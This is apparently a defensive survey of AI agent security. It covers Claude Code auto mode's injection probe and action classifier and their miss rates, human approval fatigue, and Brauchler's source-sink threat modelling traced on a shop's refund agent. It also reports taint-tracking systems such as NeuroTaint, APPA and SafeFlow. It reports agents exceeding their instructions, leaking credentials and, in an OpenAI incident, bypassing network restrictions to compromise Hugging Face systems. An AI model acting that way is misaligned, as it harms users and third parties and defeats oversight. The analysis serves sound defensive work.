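Anthropic publishes much more data. Claude Code originally asked the user before running commands or changing files. Its auto mode replaces most of these requests with automated checks and has been the default for new sessions on several subscription plans since August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the checks in detail.

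A probe scans outside content before the main model reads it. If the content looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning but still passes the content on. A separate classifier checks risky actions before they happen and can block them. It receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but not the tool results or the main model's explanations. Instructions planted in a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and neither can a hijacked main model's explanations for its actions.

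This leaves the classifier less exposed to outside influence than a monitor that reads everything, but some exposure remains. The main model chooses the tool calls after reading untrusted content, so their arguments may contain an attacker's text.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter blocks anything that looks doubtful, and a slower review then allows some of those actions. Anthropic measured the effect on three sets of actions.

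| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real cases in which Claude exceeded its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed, from 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower review made the product much less annoying but let more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Those cases involved an overeager model and no attacker, so the figure doesn't measure how often the classifier misses injections. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

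Anthropic later improved the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that wrote attacks against it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test complete agents on 72 injection scenarios, running each one ten times. No attacks succeeded against three current Claude models in auto mode. Auto mode's screening made little difference, because attacks on the same models without it succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. Screening made a much larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where an automatic reviewer cut successful attacks from 137 of 720 (19.03%) to 42 (5.83%). OpenAI has since updated that reviewer.

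The 720 attempts, none of which succeeded, repeated the same 72 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 720 independent attempts would be. If those scenarios were a random sample, up to about 4% of similar ones could still work. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that Rehberger found an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode within three weeks of Anthropic's announcement. In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Crosley reports that the attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that two versions of a variant succeeded in three and four of five. These samples are tiny, but they show that a researcher who studies the product can find an attack that works even after every attack in a fixed set has failed.

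### Classifiers compared with people

Auto mode should be judged against the approval requests it replaces, not against perfect security. Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, and Anthropic tested how much attention people pay to them. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, a research company replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

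The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Data from real use showed a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own modes, so differences between users or tasks could explain some of the gap.

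This evidence strengthens the argument that a good classifier can be better than a tired person. It doesn't justify giving an agent unlimited power, and Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to production systems themselves.

### Limits outside the model

Anthropic treats classifiers as one layer of defense because they affect only how likely an agent is to do something harmful. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts on one benchmark, but in 5% to 6% of cases after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses. Restrictions on files, passwords and network connections limit the damage an agent can do. For example, repeated attacks can't make it reveal a password that is never stored where it can read it.

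An internal exercise in February 2026 showed why screening for injections isn't always enough. A researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a task that looked routine but included sending out cloud credentials. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, a classifier that compared Claude's actions with the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Blocking the network connection or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have prevented the leak.

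Ordinary code can also fail if it checks the wrong thing. An outside researcher found that a malicious file could make Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, upload a user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The software that controlled network traffic allowed the upload because it was going to Anthropic, an approved destination. Anthropic fixed this by also checking that each request belonged to the user's own session, which doesn't depend on how an attacker words an injection.

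OpenAI discovered a similar gap with no outside attacker involved. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which agents under test had restricted network access but could make requests through a shared service for downloading software. They used it to reach the wider internet, then compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. In both cases, the system trusted an approved intermediary without checking everything that could pass through it.

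Anthropic sees the same danger when one AI agent passes work to another. A sub-agent can protect the main agent by reading untrusted content and returning only structured facts. But if developers trust its output more than the original content because it came from their own system, they give attackers a new way to attack the main agent. Claude Code therefore reviews a sub-agent's actions before its results go back to the main agent. If the review finds a problem, Anthropic adds a warning to the results instead of discarding them, so the main agent still reads whatever the sub-agent wrote.

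## Tracing untrusted content through a system

Anyone who analyses a system's security has to decide where to stop tracing each path of untrusted content. A developer who trusts a sub-agent's report because it came from inside the company has stopped one step too early. A sanitiser is a tempting place to stop because it is often the last component that developers built to deal with attacks.

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026) uses a small example to show why the whole path matters. Three agent tools contain the same operation, which runs a command on the computer. The first passes the agent's input straight to the command. The second replaces the input with a fixed value, and the third passes the input on only after checking it against a list of allowed values. An analyst who looks only at the command would rate all three tools as equally dangerous.

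### Brauchler's three methods

In the Black Hat talk, Brauchler recommended three ways to find such paths. An analyst can carry out all of them on paper.

Trust-flow tracking means following data through an application and noting at each step how far the system can trust it. A diagram in Brauchler's slides puts a watchdog model between an attacker and a compromised application, and the trace continues past the watchdog.

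A source and sink matrix is a table with sources along one side and sinks along the other. Brauchler defines a source as any system whose output a model reads, and a sink as any system that uses a model's output, according to an August 2025 report in CSO, a publication for security managers. Under this definition, the sanitiser's JSON object is a source for the shop's main model, so an analyst has to include it in the matrix.

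Each cell describes what an attacker could achieve by getting data from that source to that sink. In the example on Brauchler's slides, other people's account descriptions can poison a user's conversation, or leak it if the interface displays formatted text. The cell for a user's own profile and the user's own answers is marked not applicable, presumably because users gain nothing by attacking themselves. A path matters only if it lets someone reach a sink they couldn't already reach.

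The remaining method, models as threat actors, dates from *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (Brauchler, 2024). Analysts imagine an attacker in place of each model and ask what that attacker could do. The 2025 slides add a more precise version, which replaces only the models that receive untrusted data. If the imaginary attacker can reach something that a real outsider shouldn't, the design has a flaw.

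A model replaced on paper can still be used in the product. Brauchler's 2024 article describes a factory that uses a model to determine when to shut down production for safety. A hostile model could keep dangerous machinery running, so the factory adds ordinary checks that can stop production under conditions known to be dangerous, regardless of the model's output.

The method gives the same result whether a model obeys half of all injections or 0.1% of them. This makes it useful for assigning permissions, because the analysis stays valid when the developer changes models, but less useful for deciding which flaws to fix first. In the abstract for the talk, Brauchler calls these strategies proven but doesn't compare teams that used them with teams that didn't.

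### The support email, traced twice

In the shop's original design, a guardrail lets the stranger's email through, and a sanitiser turns it into a category, an order number and a summary. The main model reads those three fields and can issue refunds and send email.

Suppose an analyst stops tracing the email at the sanitiser and records the JSON object as internal data. The email goes from the inbox to two models, neither of which has tools. Only the main model can call the refund tool, and it reads only data recorded as internal. The analyst finds no path from the stranger to the refund tool and approves the design. The analyst's only error is recording the JSON object as internal, because its contents still come from the stranger's email.

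If the analyst continues past the sanitiser, the matrix looks like this:

| Sink | Category | Order number | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund tool | Affects whether the main model considers a refund | Can name someone else's order | Can carry an instruction to pay |
| Email tool | Affects which reply the main model sends | Can put someone else's order details in the reply | Can carry an instruction to write to anyone |

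Two paths to the refund tool now give the stranger power the shop never meant to offer. The category isn't one of them, because any customer may choose what to complain about.

The two paths call for different fixes. An instruction in the summary works only if it gets through the sanitiser and the main model follows it, so this attack succeeds less often as models improve. An attack through the order number needs no injection. Even a perfect sanitiser will copy whatever number the stranger typed, and a valid one is easy to guess if the shop numbers its orders in sequence.

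Treating the models as attackers gives a similar result. A hostile guardrail could block genuine complaints or let everything through, but it can't write anything. A hostile sanitiser could return any category, any order number and any 200 characters. A hostile main model could refund every order in the database and email anyone. The shop has therefore given control of its refunds to a component that reads a stranger's text, even though that text passes through the guardrail and sanitiser first.

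### The redesigned shop

The shop can make three changes.

First, the shop passes the summary by reference, so an employee can read it but the main model gets only the category and the order number.

Second, customers have to log in to complain, and code checks that the order belongs to the sender's account. An email address alone isn't enough, because senders can forge it. Brauchler's slides call this kind of check trust binding. The system ties each tool call to the user's permissions and keeps the mechanism hidden from the model, so the model can't bypass it.

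Third, an employee has to approve each refund. Brauchler warns in the slides that a person could agree to what looks like a friend request while the system transfers money. The shop's code should therefore build the approval screen from the actual refund call, showing the order, amount and recipient, and never from a model's description of the call.

The analyst then traces the email again:

| What the stranger supplies | Where it goes | Worst result |
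|---|---|---|
| Category | Main model | A wrong reply, or a refund proposal that an employee has to reject |
| Order number | Code, then the main model | A proposal to refund one of the customer's own orders |
| Summary | Employee's screen | An employee believes a false claim |

When the main model uses the order number to look up the order, it gets a record from the shop's database, which may include a delivery note the customer typed at checkout. An instruction in that note would reach the main model without passing through the inbox, guardrail or sanitiser. The lookup should return only the fields the main model needs, such as the price and delivery date.

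Replacing the main model with an attacker also shows that none of the three changes restricts the email tool. Code should take the recipient's address from the account and the wording from templates. With those limits, even a fully hostile main model could only send a customer the wrong standard reply or waste an employee's time.

Some risk remains. A customer can still say that an undamaged kettle arrived cracked, and someone who steals an account can complain about its orders. Employees may also stop reading what they approve, as Anthropic's study of approval requests suggests, so the shop should cap refunds per customer. If the shop later adds an assistant that reads the stored summaries, perhaps to write a monthly report, the stranger's text will reach a model again. Someone has to repeat the trace whenever a component starts reading something new.

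The redesign also ends the shop's fully automatic refunds. The shop could reasonably exempt very small refunds from approval and accept the loss from customers who lie.

### Tracing paths through program code

The shop has only a few components. Real agent software has far more, so researchers have tried to automate the search.

Cui's program, AgentSecGraph, reads source code without running it. In 67 public agent projects with 37,542 source files, it found 23,866 operations that could affect security, such as running commands or using the network. It found evidence that an outside or agent-supplied value could reach the operation in 41% of cases, and a possible guard in 13%. The analysis took 51 minutes.

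These percentages don't measure how much of the code is vulnerable. A possible guard is any visible check, whether or not it works, and an analyst who stopped tracing at every guard would repeat the mistake in the shop's first trace. The program can also miss connections, especially in JavaScript, where its method is weaker. Of the 22 behaviours Cui examined closely enough to reproduce, one was a confirmed vulnerability, one was awaiting disclosure, and 20 had guards that held under the conditions tested.

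*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) reports a similar gap between possible and real paths for skills, which are files of instructions that extend what an agent can do. It identifies 1,566 candidate paths from skill files to sensitive operations in 11 agents, but the researchers had to run the agents to learn which paths worked.

Language models make this kind of analysis harder. A program analyser can follow the email into a model call, but the model returns new text, and nothing in the code shows how much of that text depends on the email. Stored memory also interrupts the trace. *Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (2026) explains that attacks on memory usually take place in two separate runs, one that stores the malicious text and a later one that retrieves it.

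### NeuroTaint and TaintBench

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tries to trace content through the model itself. Its tool, NeuroTaint, analyzes the log of an agent's run after the run has finished. It marks everything that came from an untrusted source and saves the marks with any stored memories, so that a note's origin is still on record when the agent retrieves the note days later.

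For each use of a sink, NeuroTaint looks for signs of the source in the tool's arguments. It begins with a unique marker that it added to the source text, and then looks for copied wording:

overlap = length of the longest shared sequence ÷ length of the shorter text

NeuroTaint allows gaps in the shared sequence, and an overlap of 0.15 is normally enough for a match. It also compares meanings, first against the whole source and then against smaller pieces of it to catch short injections in long pages. If nothing matches, it replaces the source with neutral text and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the same call. A "no" suggests that the source influenced the decision even though none of its content appears in the result.

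Cai and colleagues built a benchmark, TaintBench, with 20 scenarios for each of 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted content is meant to influence the sink in only half of the 400 scenarios. They used the benchmark to compare NeuroTaint with a version of FIDES, Microsoft's label-based system. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1 mini and counted a detection if the tool raised an alarm in at least three runs.

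| | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Flows detected, of 200 | 187 (93.5%) | 108 (54.0%) |
| False alarms, of 200 | 16 (8.0%) | 106 (53.0%) |
| Flows across sessions or agents detected, of 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Flows that affected only a decision detected, of 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flows through repeated rewriting detected, of 42 | 35 | 31 |

FIDES raised alarms almost as often when there was no flow as when there was one, so on this test an alarm was almost no evidence of a flow. This criticism isn't entirely fair, because FIDES is designed to prevent attacks and treats any path from an untrusted source as dangerous, even if nothing harmful travelled along it. Its designers intended many of these "false alarms".

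Its misses are more surprising, because the published FIDES rules label a tool call based on everything in the conversation, which should cover most cases where hostile text changes the agent's choice of tool. The version in this test relies mainly on known paths between tools, and it raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks. The comparison therefore shows more about that version than about information-flow labels in general.

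Cai and colleagues set the correct answers when they designed the scenarios, specifying in advance whether the source should influence the sink. Two of them independently reviewed all 400 templates and a sample of runs before calculating any scores. This prevented them from adjusting the answers to suit their tool, but the answers describe what each scenario was meant to do, which may differ from what the agent did. When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent, NeuroTaint's detection rate fell to 54.7%, largely because the stronger model refused many of the attacks, leaving nothing to detect.

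There are other reasons to expect worse results in practice. The same team designed NeuroTaint and the benchmark, and the benchmark's scenario groups closely match the tool's detection steps. *Ghost in the Agent* also mentions a stricter similarity threshold for "safe-control policies", 0.95 instead of the usual 0.60. If these are the scenarios without a flow, as the name suggests, NeuroTaint was less sensitive in the cases where any alarm would have been false, and the 8% false-alarm rate understates how often it would raise false alarms in practice.

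Most of NeuroTaint's false alarms occurred when the agent's output covered the same topic as the untrusted source without depending on it. It wrongly raised an alarm in all 14 of these scenarios, but in only two of the other 186 scenarios without a flow. Most useful agents act on the topic they have just read about. A refund for a cracked kettle covers the same topic as an email about the kettle, so the shop could expect an alarm for nearly every refund.

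NeuroTaint can help investigators find a path they overlooked, but it works too late to stop a payment. Its language model also reads the attacker's text, and Cai and colleagues report no test of injections aimed at that model. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on recording what agents do and finds no benchmark that covers the complete chain from source to outcome. It also finds few systems with reported protection against log tampering.

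### If taint never ends

The main objection to tracing untrusted content is that it would soon leave a system unable to do anything useful. If filtering can't remove taint, an agent that reads one web page becomes untrusted, as does everything it writes and every agent that reads its output. The SPA experiment gives this objection some support, since its label checks cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half.

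*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) tries to solve this problem without weakening the labels. Each label records how far the system trusts the data and who may read it. When data is combined, the result takes the lowest trust level among the inputs, as in SPA, and only readers allowed by every input may read it. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that if a label blocks an agent from sending something, reading more data will never unblock it, so retrying won't help. APPA instead tells the agent which of several approved ways to proceed are available.

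One approach is to read the untrusted material in a temporary branch of the conversation. The branch starts with the main conversation's label, because otherwise an agent could remove that label from data just by opening a branch. The branch returns only values that fit a fixed schema with no free text, and the system discards everything else. In an example from *APPA*, a support agent reads a public issue page this way and gets back a ticket number, a severity level and a component name.

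A hijacked branch could still return a false severity level. Kravchenko and colleagues let the deployer decide whether to trust such values, which stay untrusted by default. Deployers can also register sanitisers whose output gets a more trusted label, which amounts to endorsing everything those sanitisers produce.

Another option is to grant permission for a single call. Suppose the support agent later tries to refund a customer, which requires a manager's approval. The approval covers the exact call the system is about to make, works once, and changes no labels, so the agent can issue the refund without gaining any lasting permissions. This also avoids the trap in Brauchler's slides, where someone approves one action and gets another.

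The deployer decides in advance who may grant such permissions and for what. The authority can be a fixed rule, a person or another language model. A model that reads the complaint can be manipulated by instructions in it, as a screening model can, but the damage can't exceed what the deployer authorised that model to approve. The shop might let a model approve refunds of up to $30 and send larger ones to a manager.

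*SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed release rules instead. It is designed for groups of agents that divide up a task. One agent might read a password file, another rewrite its contents and a third email the result, and each step can look harmless by itself. SafeFlow marks sensitive sources and risky actions, copies the marks from agent to agent, and holds back any irreversible action until it has checked the whole chain.

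The defence releases the action only if the task requires it, the target is authorised, and the chain matches no forbidden pattern. Agents cannot clear a mark by explaining why the action is safe. Nobody grants exceptions during a run, so the developer has to provide the rules and the record of authorised targets beforehand. However, language models extract the evidence the rules are applied to, and hostile text can mislead them. A false notice of authorisation planted in retrieved text raised attack success from 12.7% to 15.4%.

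The table compares each system with unprotected agents. The APPA figures are averages over three models, and half of the runs used a prompt that encouraged the agent to follow instructions in outside content.

| System and test | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| APPA on Bench-Corp | 91.0% → 89.2% | 32.8% → 0.0% |
| APPA on AgentThreatBench | 89.7% → 70.8% | 36.7% → 0.0% |
| SafeFlow on four benchmarks | 95.0% → 90.6% | 69.3% → 12.7% |

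APPA therefore reduced performance by between two and 19 percentage points. The lower figure probably understates the loss, because Kravchenko and colleagues wrote Bench-Corp's 20 office tasks themselves to exercise APPA's features. The higher figure may overstate it, because about two-fifths of APPA's failures on AgentThreatBench came from three tasks in which the agent gave a correct answer without an exact phrase that the scoring program required.

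The same experiments show how seriously over-tainting limits a system that can only block. With GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of Bench-Corp tasks. Without temporary branches it completed 56.5%, and without the list of ways forward it completed 35%. No attack succeeded against any of these versions, so the recovery features restored more than half of the agent's usefulness with no measured loss of security.

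SafeFlow's results are weaker evidence about untrusted content. Many of its test cases are harmful requests from the user. Most of its marks track secrets and dangerous actions, and only one tracks outside text meant to take control. Attackers who adapted to SafeFlow succeeded 22.7% of the time.

Dai and colleagues also tested what happens when taint stops spreading early. In one version of SafeFlow, only three of the seven kinds of mark could pass from one agent to another. With this restriction, the attack success rate rose from 12.7% to 22.8%, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell slightly, from 90.6% to 88.7%.

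The shop can avoid most over-tainting without either system by starting a new conversation for each complaint. One stranger's email then can't restrict how the main model treats the next customer, as long as nothing from the email goes into memory the conversations share.
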